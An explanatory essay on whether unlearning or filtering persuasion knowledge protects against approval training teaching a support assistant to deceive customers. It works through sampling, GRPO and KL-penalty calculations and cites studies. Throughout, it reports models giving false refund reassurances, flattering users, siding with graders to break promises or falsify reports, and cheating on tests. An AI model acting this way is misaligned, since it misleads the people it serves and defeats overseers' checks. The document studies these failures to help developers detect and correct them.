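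OpenAI's tests missed the problem too. Most of its behavioural test results looked good, and none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial had liked it.

This is weaker evidence about cause than the controlled experiments. Changes to memory and to how recent the data was may also have contributed, and OpenAI says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift. To isolate the effect of the feedback, the company would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the thumbs data and one without. The update also provides little evidence about removing persuasion knowledge, since flattery is a very simple way to please people and GPT-4o already knew how to flatter.

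### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn to consider what its grader rewards and act accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader was an automated system, not a person.

The researchers wrote many fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, claiming that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while its leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents claiming the opposite. A model that ignores what the grader rewards should follow the leadership in both cases. The researchers used fine-tuning because a model that read these claims in its prompt might not believe them or might realise it was being tested.

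In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then found it could not finish without breaking the promise. The late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. A task in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar result.

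Højmark and colleagues also looked at harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often against users, leadership and EU law. This increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. Choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. A version of another OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on tests was also much more responsive to the grader, with an average gap of 86 points instead of 33.

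All of this required knowing only that a grader existed and what the grader wanted, not how to persuade anyone. A persuasion filter would not remove that knowledge of the grader. The shop's assistant could learn from a staff manual that customers rate a conversation as soon as it ends. If it used this fact, it might infer that a false reassurance would score well before it had ever tried one. Højmark and colleagues suggest that chatbots trained on human ratings may be most aware of what earns approval in conversations, but the tasks described here involved writing code or filing reports, not ordinary chat.

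### Which exploits need knowledge of people

Exploits that depend on what the rater can't see need almost no knowledge of people. A language model must be able to write the lie that a refund has gone through, but support assistants write the same sentence every day when it's true. Showing raters the error message would probably do more good than removing persuasion knowledge, much as the white lines helped with the robot arm.

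A model can also learn by trial and error whom to deceive, if something in the conversation predicts how the user will rate it. But in the test with favourite colours, half of the users were exploitable. If only 2% were, the model would get far fewer examples of each possible sign, and having already learned what vulnerable people tend to say could greatly reduce the training it needs. Filtering out text that teaches this might therefore delay targeting when exploitable users are rare and the signs are subtle.

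A convincing argument for a false claim is much harder to produce by chance. The model needs knowledge of what good evidence looks like and how to keep an argument consistent before ratings can favour its more convincing attempts. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model already had this knowledge, as does any model that can argue for a correct answer. The knowledge is part of persuasive skill, but removing it would also make the model bad at explaining things.

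A filter could most realistically remove specialised persuasion techniques. None of these experiments shows approval training leading a model to something as refined as implementation intentions, the technique that increased petition signatures. If a simple lie already gets a thumbs-up, a more sophisticated technique can add little to the score.

When the developer penalised the lie, the booking assistant learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, which takes a little more understanding of customers than a false confirmation does. Removing persuasion knowledge may therefore be most useful alongside a filter for crude manipulation, because the model would be less likely to write the subtler replies that the filter misses. Even then the benefit could be small, since a model can cast doubt on a trip to New York with an ordinary remark about the weather.

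## Calculating whether approval training will find a removed behaviour

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an answer only if the model writes it during training. If a developer has made manipulative answers rare enough, approval training may finish before the model produces one. The outcome depends on how rare these answers are, how many answers the training samples, how much more approval a manipulative answer earns than an honest one, and how strongly the training keeps the model near its starting point. Nobody has published these figures for a model with its persuasion knowledge removed, so the calculations for the shop's support assistant use invented numbers.

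### How often the answer appears

Suppose that whenever a refund has failed, the assistant tells the customer that her money is on its way with probability p. In N such conversations, the expected number of lies is pN, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With N = 100,000 and p = 1 in 100, the developer should expect 1,000 lies. If removal cuts p to 1 in 100,000, the expected number falls to one, but the chance of at least one is still 63%. To lower that chance to 5%, p would have to be about 1 in 2 million.

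Only conversations in which the lie would increase approval count towards N. If one training conversation in 50 concerns a failed refund, then 100,000 conversations contain 2,000 opportunities, and at p = 1 in 100,000 the chance that the model lies at least once is only 2%.

A p this low is hard to confirm. A developer who tests the assistant on 1,000 failed refunds and sees no lies can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.3%. At that rate, 100,000 failed refunds would produce 300 lies.

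### From one lie to a habit

A single lie in training does little by itself. How far it moves the model depends on the algorithm, and a common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give its central formula. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the training signal for each answer is its advantage:

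advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

GRPO reinforces a successful reply more strongly when success is rare in its group. If one reply in a group of eight is a lie with a reward of 1 and the seven honest replies get 0, the lie's advantage is about 2.6. If four of the eight are lies, each has an advantage of 1. But when all eight replies get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens in nearly every group when the lie is very rare.

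This makes removal good at buying time. In the simplest model of training, a single adjustable number sets the log odds of lying, and each step moves it in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (average reward for lying − average reward for honesty).

At p = 1 in 100,000, training pushes the assistant towards lying about a thousandth as strongly as at p = 1 in 100, because so few samples contain the lie. By this calculation, the assistant takes about 900 times as long to start lying in half of these conversations. The rate of lying shows no visible change for most of that time, then climbs quickly. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how the starting model shapes what reinforcement learning does, through what it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Some researchers propose removing harmful tendencies before reinforcement learning for much the same reason.

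The factor of 900 holds only if nothing else raises p in the meantime. A real model uses the same weights for many kinds of reply, so training on other conversations could make the lie more or less likely before any customer has rewarded it.

### What the drift penalty allows

Many developers add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was when the training began. This penalty has an exact effect on where the training would end if it ran to completion. Let π₀(x) be the reference model's probability of writing reply x to a given customer, π(x) the trained model's, and r(x) the reward. The training maximises

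average of r(x) − β × average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

with both averages taken over the trained model's own replies. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the total, so r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging gives

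π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. If every lie earns one reward and every honest reply earns another, Z cancels when we compare them:

new odds of lying = old odds × exp(reward advantage / β).

Removal reduces the old odds. If it cuts them by a factor of 1,000, an extra reward advantage of β × log 1,000, or about 6.9β, cancels the cut. The table shows the final rate of lying when the reward advantage is 1.

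| β | Odds multiplied by | Final rate, starting from 1 in 100 | Final rate, starting from 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a strong penalty, removal decides the outcome. With a weak one it makes no practical difference.

This calculation is an illustration. It assumes that training reaches its optimum, which real runs usually don't, and that the reward stays fixed, although customers may grow suspicious of an assistant that often lies. It also assumes that the model can change its behaviour towards this customer without changing it elsewhere, and that all lies earn the same reward. If some lies please customers much more than others, the exponential gives those lies the most weight, so the true advantage is larger than one calculated from the average lie.

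The reward also matters more than removal in this formula, because the starting odds only multiply the result, while the reward advantage is in the exponent. At β = 0.1, halving the advantage from 1 to 0.5 divides the final odds by 148, as much as a removal method that made the lie 148 times rarer. If raters could see the error message and marked the lie below an honest answer, the advantage would be negative, and training would make the lie rarer.

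The "old odds" are those of the reference model, and a developer can easily choose the wrong reference. If the shop removes the lie by unlearning but keeps the original model as the reference, the penalty pulls the assistant back towards a model that lies once in 100 replies, and at the optimum the unlearning has no effect.

Repeated rounds of training also weaken the penalty. Suppose the shop retrains its assistant every month on new ratings, each time using the latest version as the reference. Each round then multiplies the odds of the lie again. If one round multiplies them by 7.4, which corresponds to an advantage of twice β, a removal that cut the odds a thousandfold delays the lie by about three and a half rounds. The version of GRPO that Zaradoukas and colleagues use refreshes its reference in this way.

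A developer can turn the same measure of drift into a check. To raise a behaviour from probability p to probability q, the model's replies must drift by at least

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For the assistant to tell the lie in half of all replies, it must drift by at least 1.6 if it starts at 1 in 100, or at least 5.1 if it starts at 1 in 100,000. If the measured drift on failed refunds is only 1, the assistant can't have learned to lie half the time from either starting point. The drift has to be measured on failed refunds specifically, because if they make up one conversation in 1,000, even a drift of 5.1 on them adds only about 0.005 to the overall average.

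### Removing answers by reward

Reinforcement learning can also be a removal method, and it then runs into the same sampling problem from the other side. Zaradoukas and colleagues reward a model with 1 if its answer contains none of a list of forbidden terms and 0 if it contains any. If p₀ is the original chance of a forbidden term, they prove under their assumptions that after T updates the chance is at most

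p_T ≤ (1 − ηε)^T × p₀,

where η is the size of each update and ε limits how far one update can move the model's probabilities. If ηε is 0.01, for example, each update removes at least 1% of the remaining leakage, and a thousandfold cut takes about 690 updates.

The bound approaches zero but never reaches it. Because it is an upper bound, this doesn't prove that any leakage remains. We should still expect some, because a language model converts its internal scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is never exactly zero. Every possible answer therefore keeps some probability after any finite number of steps, though that probability might be far too small to matter.

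In practice the leakage probably falls more slowly than the bound implies. The proof assumes that every update shrinks the probability of every forbidden answer by the same factor. But when no answer in a group contains a forbidden term, all the answers get the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. With groups of eight, about 7.7% contain a forbidden answer when the leakage is 1%, and only 0.008% do when it is 1 in 100,000. Training therefore loses most of its effect well before it has eliminated the forbidden answers.

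Zaradoukas and colleagues did see leakage level off. They suggest that small groups, the drift penalty and noise in the rewards act as if each update mixed a small share α of the original model back in:

next leakage ≤ (1 − α)(1 − ηε) × current leakage + α × original leakage.

If α is 0.01 and ηε is 0.05, this inequality allows leakage to settle at 17% of its original level, no matter how long training runs.

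The measured effect was weaker still. Zaradoukas and colleagues applied the method to facts about famous people in a 3.8-billion-parameter model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's recall fell from 0.52 to 0.42 on ordinary questions and from 0.60 to 0.48 on prompts designed to get round the unlearning. Negative preference optimization, which trained on far more text about each person, lowered recall on ordinary questions to 0.26. The researchers acknowledge that their reward acts on the words in an answer, so it is unclear whether the model has lost the facts or only stopped writing them.

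The effect may be small partly because the training kept the model so close to the original. The measured drift was about 0.05, from which Zaradoukas and colleagues calculate that the model's usefulness could fall by at most 0.16 on a 0-to-1 scale. The same inequality limits the change in any score on that scale, including recall of the forgotten facts. If the drift on whole answers about these people was also that small, the model could have forgotten little.

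### Recovering unlearned facts by reward

In a 2026 test of another unlearning method, LUNAR, a researcher used it to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget a set of invented legal contracts. LUNAR edits a single matrix in one layer of the network so that the model says it doesn't know when asked about a forgotten subject. After the edit, the model still gave a few right answers about the contracts.

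The unlearned model gave the right answer about 5% of the time when asked once, but with 16 attempts per question, it got about 30% of the questions right at least once. The researcher then trained it with GRPO, rewarding answers whose wording overlapped enough with the correct one. The model never saw the correct answers as training examples. After five passes through the data, its first attempt was right 60% of the time. Directly reversing LUNAR's edit brought accuracy to 100%. If that was the original accuracy, the reward training had a recovery fraction of 58%.

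The sampling formula shows that leakage was uneven before this training. If the model had had a 5% chance of answering each question correctly, 16 attempts would have produced at least one right answer on 56% of the questions. They did so on only 30%, so the model must have answered some questions correctly fairly often and others almost never. A developer who measured only the average would have missed the questions whose answers were most likely to return first.

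The final 60% is also well above 30%, so training restored answers to many questions the model had failed 16 times. More sampling during training could have found some of those answers. Training on the questions whose answers did leak may also have helped with the rest, because the largest weight changes were in the layers before LUNAR's edit. These changes seem to have let the model bypass the edit, which would have worked for every question the edit blocked.

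For approval training, this is the most direct evidence that rewards alone can restore something a developer has removed from a model. The experiment still differs considerably from the persuasion case, because the facts were artificial, the edit was confined to one layer, and the reward came from a program that knew the right answers. Without a comparison model that was never taught the facts, it is also hard to tell how much the model recovered and how much it learned from feedback on its guesses. Raters have no answer key for manipulation, but they don't need one, because the assistant only has to learn which replies they like.

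### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The LUNAR model could already give some of the right answers, but a filtered model may have no skilled manipulation for training to amplify. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model abilities it lacks.

They usually test this by letting a model attempt each problem k times and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for the lie. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the originals with one or a few attempts, but fewer with very many. They concluded that the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do. The 2025 work on ProRL trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and the trained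 model could solve some problems that the original failed however many attempts it had.

The two findings can be reconciled. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 1%. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, a training run that sampled 100,000 answers would produce about 100 correct ones to reward. An ability that seems new in the test may therefore have been present before training but rarely shown.

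*Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that "diverse task experts are dense around pretrained weights". Its training method tries random changes to a model's weights, checks which ones help, and combines the results. If guessing can find good specialists so close to a pretrained model, reinforcement learning may not have to build much. That would be a problem for unlearning, which usually leaves a model near its original weights. The finding is less informative about filtering, because a model trained on filtered data starts from different weights, and nobody seems to have looked for skilled persuaders near them.

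Reinforcement learning can also remove abilities. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses training on problems with checkable answers and derives a threshold that an approach must exceed before the model adopts it. A correct but less general approach can fall below the threshold and become rarer, while easier, more widely applicable approaches become more common. If approval training works similarly, plain flattery, which works on many customers, might replace a specialised persuasion technique that suits only a few. The developer would then see a lot of crude manipulation and very little refined manipulation, whether or not a filter had removed the refined kind.

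Whichever side is right, the model needs no new ability to give the false reassurance about a refund. The dispute matters more for techniques that people took a long time to discover, because the filtered model could be so unlikely to produce them at first that training would not realistically sample them.

### Reaching the lie in steps

A low starting probability offers less protection if milder versions of the behaviour also earn approval. Suppose the assistant can get to the lie through two milder replies:

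- Vague optimism, such as "Refunds usually come through in the end", which makes up 5% of its replies to failed refunds.
- A hopeful guess, such as "It should be on its way", which the assistant adds to 1% of its optimistic replies.
- The lie itself, "It's on its way", which it writes in 2% of the replies that go as far as a hopeful guess.

The chance of the lie is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 100,000. Without intermediate steps, a model would need about 100,000 attempts on average to produce it. But customers prefer vague optimism to bad news, so training soon makes 95% of replies optimistic. The hopeful guess then appears in almost 1% of replies, and customers like that even better. Once the hopeful guess also reaches 95%, the lie appears in 1.9% of replies, or 1,900 in 100,000.

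If each stage becomes the norm before the next begins, finding the three steps takes about 20 + 100 + 50 = 170 attempts, plus the training needed to establish each one. The waiting times add because the model takes one step at a time, whereas the probabilities would multiply if it had to take all three at once. This also suggests how reinforcement learning could produce something the original model would almost never write, even if each step only makes replies the model already gives more common.

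Approval training can reach the lie only if each step towards it raises ratings. If customers found "Refunds usually come through in the end" more annoying than a plain answer, training would make vague optimism rarer and would not reach the lie. Each step is likely to raise ratings, though, because replies can become gradually more comforting and ratings can rise with them. The experiments with simulated users are consistent with this, since training on borderline replies was enough to produce a harmful model.

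A developer should therefore measure the starting probability of the mildest reply that customers would reward for the wrong reason, which matters more than the starting probability of the lie. Flattering and over-optimistic replies are common in ordinary writing, so neither filtering nor unlearning is likely to make them rare without making the assistant cold. It may be more practical to stop rewarding one of the later steps towards the lie. If the developer checked every claim about a refund against the shop's records and penalised the unfounded ones, the assistant might stop at vague optimism.

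### Traits that spread between situations

The calculations so far treat the lie as a reply to one kind of conversation, in which a refund has failed. But the lie may also result from a broader trait, such as telling people what they want to hear, and training on other conversations can strengthen that trait.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the pressures making some traits more common during reinforcement learning. They wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested the framework in several kinds of reinforcement learning. They argue that developers need to know which pressures make an unwanted trait more common so they can design interventions that address its cause.

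The formula for the drift penalty gives some intuition for how a trait can spread. As β falls, and reward counts for more, the rate p of any trait changes in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (average reward of replies with the trait − average reward of replies without it).

Approval training can strengthen a trait that is only correlated with higher reward. If replies that end on good news tend to earn more thumbs-up, perhaps because most of them report refunds that went through, the habit of ending on good news can grow. If the assistant carries that habit over to a failed refund, it has to invent the good news. So even if a developer had reduced the lie to 1 in 100,000, training on thousands of honest, cheerful conversations could bring it back.

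*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training selects reasoning about reward over behaviour that happens to earn it. In the model, more diverse training can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability takes about the same multiple of extra diversity to offset. For example, if tripling the variety of tasks offset one tenfold cut (an invented figure), a thousandfold cut would take 27 times the variety. Nobody knows whether manipulation follows the same line, but a general-purpose chatbot learns from a far wider range of conversations than the shop's assistant, so the same removal might protect it less.

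Traits don't always spread in this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment in which later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more and more with their grader. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on one model, and Olmo 3 and o3 may differ in how long and how varied their training was. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't infer that a trait has spread just because a model went through reinforcement learning, and would need to compare versions from the start and end of that run.

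## Ordering removal, approval training and tests

A developer can act against manipulation before, during or after approval training. Acting beforehand makes manipulative replies rarer when training on the ratings begins. During training, the developer can penalise such replies as they appear, and afterwards can try to undo whatever the model learned from the ratings. No published experiment appears to have compared all three on persuasion. Evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour suggests that removing manipulation first mainly delays its return, and that the developer has to use the delay to find and correct the ratings that reward it.

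### The case for removing tendencies first

Sondej and colleagues want to remove tendencies such as deceptiveness and sycophancy before reinforcement learning starts. They consider reinforcement learning the main source of misbehaviour in current models, but think it can only strengthen what a model already does. They expect tendencies to be harder than facts to separate from general abilities, and they acknowledge that some may return during reinforcement learning.

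Their main critic in the online discussion was evidently Fabien Roger, since Sondej refers to the critic's paper with Aghyad Deeb. Roger asked what removal adds to ordinary safety training. He argued that developers already know how to train behaviour, so they don't need removal to get a model that never tries to manipulate anyone. Making manipulation hard to relearn would require taking some information out of the weights, but Roger did not see what that information would be or what the forget set would contain.

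Sondej answered that trained good behaviour would be enough if it lasted, but that later changes to a model are likely to disturb it. The group hopes to make a tendency harder to restore than suppression alone does, so that low-effort attempts fail, but it does not expect to make restoring it impossible.

Roger then argued that a developer who can recognise bad behaviour during training can simply give it a low score, while one who can't recognise it reliably has to remove it in cases that are easy to check and hope that the effect spreads. The model might instead learn to behave well only where checking is easy, and Roger doubted that removal would prevent this any better than heavy penalties do. Roger thought developers would probably do better to look harder for bad behaviour and fix the training tasks that reward it.

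It is easy to check what the shop's support assistant told a customer about her refund, but hard to check whether it gently talked her out of complaining. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained started using this kind of gentle discouragement once a filter penalised its lies.

Sondej conceded that a model would probably learn to behave this way, especially if the developer removed obvious manipulation while the ratings were rewarding the subtle kind. This is a reason to finish the removal before the model is trained on any ratings. Sondej hopes that removing the obvious cases would then remove the subtle ones too, but is very unsure that it would.

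The two also agreed that simple unlearning is much the same thing as a negative reward, so a better way of doing one could improve the other. The group's own improvement is to make fewer changes to the model. For each weight i, it compares the change uᵢ that unlearning calls for with the change rᵢ that training on the retain set calls for, and

changes weight i only if uᵢ and rᵢ have the same sign.

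Unlearning then skips any weight change that would harm the knowledge to be kept. Combined with simulated relearning, this beat TAR, the best earlier method the group tested, by 40%. However, fine-tuning could still bring back a tendency to make threats.

Much of this disagreement depends on how well the developer can recognise manipulation. A penalty affects only flagged replies. Removal might also make unflagged manipulative replies rarer, but nobody has shown that it does. When a developer can flag a behaviour reliably, the odds calculation favours the penalty.

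### Acting during or after the training

Roger considered it reasonable to train against bad behaviour before, during or after reinforcement learning. Training beforehand may stop the model from trying the behaviour, but later training on other things can gradually remove the effect. Training during reinforcement learning avoids that problem but may teach the model to behave only where someone checks. Training afterwards works only if the correction extends to faults that the developer has not found.

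Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the last two in *Conditional misalignment*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. For example, models trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

In one experiment, mixing ordinary helpful conversations into the training data hid GPT-4o's tendency to give harmful answers from the standard test without removing it. Researchers trained the model on a mixture of these conversations and insecure code. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with the same kind of prompt when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

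In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. This worked much better. Harmful answers were still about ten times as common with the Python format as without it, but even with it they appeared only 0.41% of the time. Good training at the end can therefore be effective, although *Announcing Geodesic Research* warns that misbehaviour learned during reinforcement learning may be harder to remove.

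Mixing good examples into reinforcement learning has had some success. OpenAI added a small amount of training on good conduct under pressure to a realistic reinforcement learning run, and the model became more truthful and did better on dozens of other tests, including tests of deception. Williams and colleagues had much less success with safety examples, perhaps because their simulated users kept rewarding manipulation during training.

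These results also affect how a developer should test. An assistant that learned to falsely reassure users when refunds failed might still answer general questions about honesty well, so the test conversations need to closely resemble the ones in which it earned the ratings, including the payment system's error message.

### How long suppression lasts

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a suppressed behaviour returns after further training. The researchers first taught a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a note that a senior researcher at MIT had chosen that answer. They then suppressed the cheating and trained the model again, either on more examples of cheating or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems.

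Their own method is PEARL, or prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning. It is a variant of GRPO, which runs out of things to correct once a model mostly behaves, because the model rarely begins a bad answer. PEARL begins some bad answers for it. For each prompt x, the model writes a group of continuations from

- x alone, and
- x followed by the first k tokens of a bad answer saved earlier, with k chosen at random.

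Training scores only the part the model adds. For example, the shop's assistant might be given the opening "Good news, your refund is" and would earn a reward for breaking off to say that the refund had failed.

The table shows how often a 20-billion-parameter model cheated on questions that it answered correctly without the hint. The rate was 70.3% before suppression. It had been 26.1% before the researchers taught the model to cheat, so the model was already somewhat inclined to follow hints.

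| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

These figures give a recovery fraction after 2,000 cheating examples of 46% for supervised fine-tuning, 47% for GRPO and 29% for PEARL. After unrelated training it was between 3% and 9%. Approval training could be like the unrelated training if the ratings reward honest replies, or more like training on the fault itself if they reward false reassurance.

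PEARL did not always last longest. On a four-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning held up better against 2,000 cheating examples. According to He and colleagues, this was because the fault was narrow, so correct answers to hinted questions could address it directly.

PEARL did best against a broader fault. The researchers trained the larger model on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful, then used general safety data to suppress the harmful answers. PEARL reduced the rate to 1.0%, and training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code raised it only to 1.7%. The same training raised the rate from 3.2% to 6.3% after GRPO, and from 3.8% to 14.8% after supervised fine-tuning. In a model that had never had the fault, it raised the rate from 1.5% to 26.5%. All three methods had therefore done more than remove the fault, since even perfect removal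 would leave the model as easy to corrupt as one that had never had it.

This gives some support to Roger's preference for better training over removal, since PEARL works by reward and doesn't try to remove information from the weights. But PEARL needs a judge that can recognise the fault, both to collect the bad answers and to score the new ones. He and colleagues warn that the judge may do worse when the behaviour is subtle or depends on context, as manipulation often does. Their further training also consisted only of imitating examples, without ratings.

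An earlier version of the work, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, tested whether training a model not to cheat by following hints also affects a second fault, writing exploitable code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning nearly eliminated the cheating but left the model writing exploitable code 86.0% of the time. GRPO and PEARL reduced this to 41.5% and 46.5%, about the same as in the original model, even though neither trained on the code. So correction by reward can spread to a fault the developer did not target, as Sondej hopes removal will. However, something in the prompt triggered both of these faults, and subtle manipulation may have no such trigger.

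### The objection from ignorance

An online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) raised the objection that removing knowledge before approval training might make some failures worse. The paper tested how text about AI affects models trained on it. Filtering such text out of the training data reduced misbehavior, but adding text in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the total, reduced it far more than filtering alone.

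A commenter argued that filtering has a hidden drawback. A model that has read nothing about cheating on tests will probably cheat less often at first. But if it eventually cheats and training accidentally rewards it, it will have no background knowledge to help it interpret what happened. It may learn something much broader and worse than "this test has a flaw", and it will be less likely to notice the fault and correct itself.

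The same could happen with false reassurance. An assistant trained on text about customer service has learned that agents sometimes say soothing things that aren't true, and that this is a recognised failing, distinct from ordinary kindness. If an assistant without that background gets a thumbs-up for such a lie, it might learn that accuracy doesn't matter whenever a customer is upset.

One of the paper's researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering out text about AI, partly because filtering would leave models badly informed about AI risks. They preferred adding good examples. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that the earlier work did not test whether the effects of this kind of early training survive the reinforcement learning used on frontier models.

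The evidence on the objection is indirect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to give a model the relevant background in advance by training it on documents that presented cheating on tasks as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers stayed consistent with this belief in debates and under hostile questioning, but the belief did not prevent wider misbehaviour when the model later learned to cheat. Stating in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable there did reduce the wider misbehaviour, to about the level of models that never learned to cheat.

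A model's reading may therefore matter less than the prompt it is given while it is being rewarded, which would weaken the objection. But the documents taught one specific belief, and a filter for persuasion would remove a whole body of knowledge. The prompt is also an incomplete remedy. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to write wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the instruction in place. When they tested it with the same instruction, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were harmful, although the instruction was to answer everything except trivia honestly and helpfully.

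A developer could also keep the knowledge and try to control when the model acts on it. Young, a researcher at Geodesic, reports training a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a mode marked by a special token. This made misbehaviour learned later spread more selectively. Kyle O'Brien, also of Geodesic, says a related approach has had modestly positive results but is not yet ready for production.

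A developer could test this objection by rewarding a filtered and an unfiltered assistant for the same number of false reassurances about refunds, then measuring how often each misleads customers about other things. If the filtered assistant does so more often, filtering has increased the harm from accidentally rewarding false reassurances.

### A staged procedure

Whatever the best timing is, a developer can combine removal with tests of whether it is working. Take the shop's assistant as an example, with all numbers invented. Its rates of false reassurance roughly follow the simple model of training used in the odds calculation.

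Before changing anything, the developer tests the original model and a never-taught model. The tests include a quiz on persuasion, 500 conversations about failed refunds, and a set of honest and fraudulent emails to tell apart. A test fails if both models get the same score, because it then can't show whether removal worked. In the example, the original scores 62% on the quiz and the never-taught model 34%, so the quiz is usable. The original misleads 6 of the 500 customers and the never-taught model 5, which is an early warning that false reassurance has little to do with the knowledge in the quiz.

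Because of that warning, the developer then makes the model unlearn both the textbook material and a collection of its own false reassurances. The quiz score falls to 35%, and the assistant misleads 2 customers in 500. These results don't suggest damage, because the score is not far below the never-taught model's and the assistant still spots nearly all the fraudulent emails.

The developer then tries to bring the knowledge back, using copies of the model, in three ways:

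- Fine-tuning on harmless material, some of it in the same form as the removed text. The removal has failed if the unlearned model regains more than the never-taught model learns from the same data. Here they reach 39% and 38%.
- Context. If a mere request to reconsider raises the quiz score, the knowledge was still in the weights. Here the score stays at 35%. With the complaints handbook in the prompt, both models score about 60%, which no removal could prevent, so the developer has to control which documents the assistant can open.
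- Re-derivation. The developer asks both models to come up with ten removed techniques without hints. If only the unlearned model succeeds, the removal left something behind. If both succeed, the techniques follow from knowledge that the developer chose to keep, and removing them again would be pointless. Here each model finds two.

Once the assistant has passed every test of removal, approval training can start. The developer divides the training into stages and saves a version of the assistant after each. Højmark and colleagues could show that o3 increasingly sided with its grader only because they had versions from different points in one run. The stages have to be short because a rare behaviour can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. If a behaviour goes from almost absent to a serious problem within one stage, the stages were too long. The developer also puts a second assistant,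 which did not go through removal, through the same training. If the two get worse at the same rate, the removal made no difference.

After each stage, the developer repeats the quiz and the 500 refund conversations. Customers rate the replies after seeing only the conversation, while a smaller group of checkers rates them after also seeing the payment records. This step fails if customers are increasingly pleased with replies that the checkers reject.

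Finally, the developer has to set a threshold for stopping before seeing any results. The shop decides to stop if the assistant misleads 11 or more of the 500 customers. An assistant that misleads 1% of customers on average would reach this threshold about 1% of the time, and one that misleads 4% would stay below it about as rarely. If the assistant reaches the threshold and the shop raises it because customers seem happy, the threshold has failed.

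| Version | Persuasion quiz | Customers misled, out of 500 | Replies customers approve | Replies checkers approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After removal | 35% | 2 | 30% | 80% |
| After stage 1 | 35% | 3 | 30% | 80% |
| After stage 2 | 36% | 4 | 30% | 79% |
| After stage 3 | 35% | 7 | 31% | 79% |
| After stage 4 | 35% | 46 | 36% | 73% |

At stage 4 the recovery fraction on the quiz is zero, so the assistant has regained none of the removed persuasion knowledge. A developer who looked only at the quiz and the customers' ratings would conclude that the removal had worked and that service had then improved modestly. But the assistant has also begun to tell nearly one customer in ten that a failed refund is on its way, which it can do without the removed knowledge.

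The removal delayed the threshold by three stages. The assistant without the removal reached it after stage 1, when it misled 21 customers. The delay would have been a good time to check what behavior the ratings were rewarding.

### Correcting the feedback

Running the unlearning again would bring the number of misled customers in the example back down to 2. But customers would still approve 90% of false reassurances and only 30% of honest reports that a refund has failed, so after four more stages of training on these ratings, the assistant would again mislead about 46 customers. The shop would have to repeat the removal for as long as it kept training this way.

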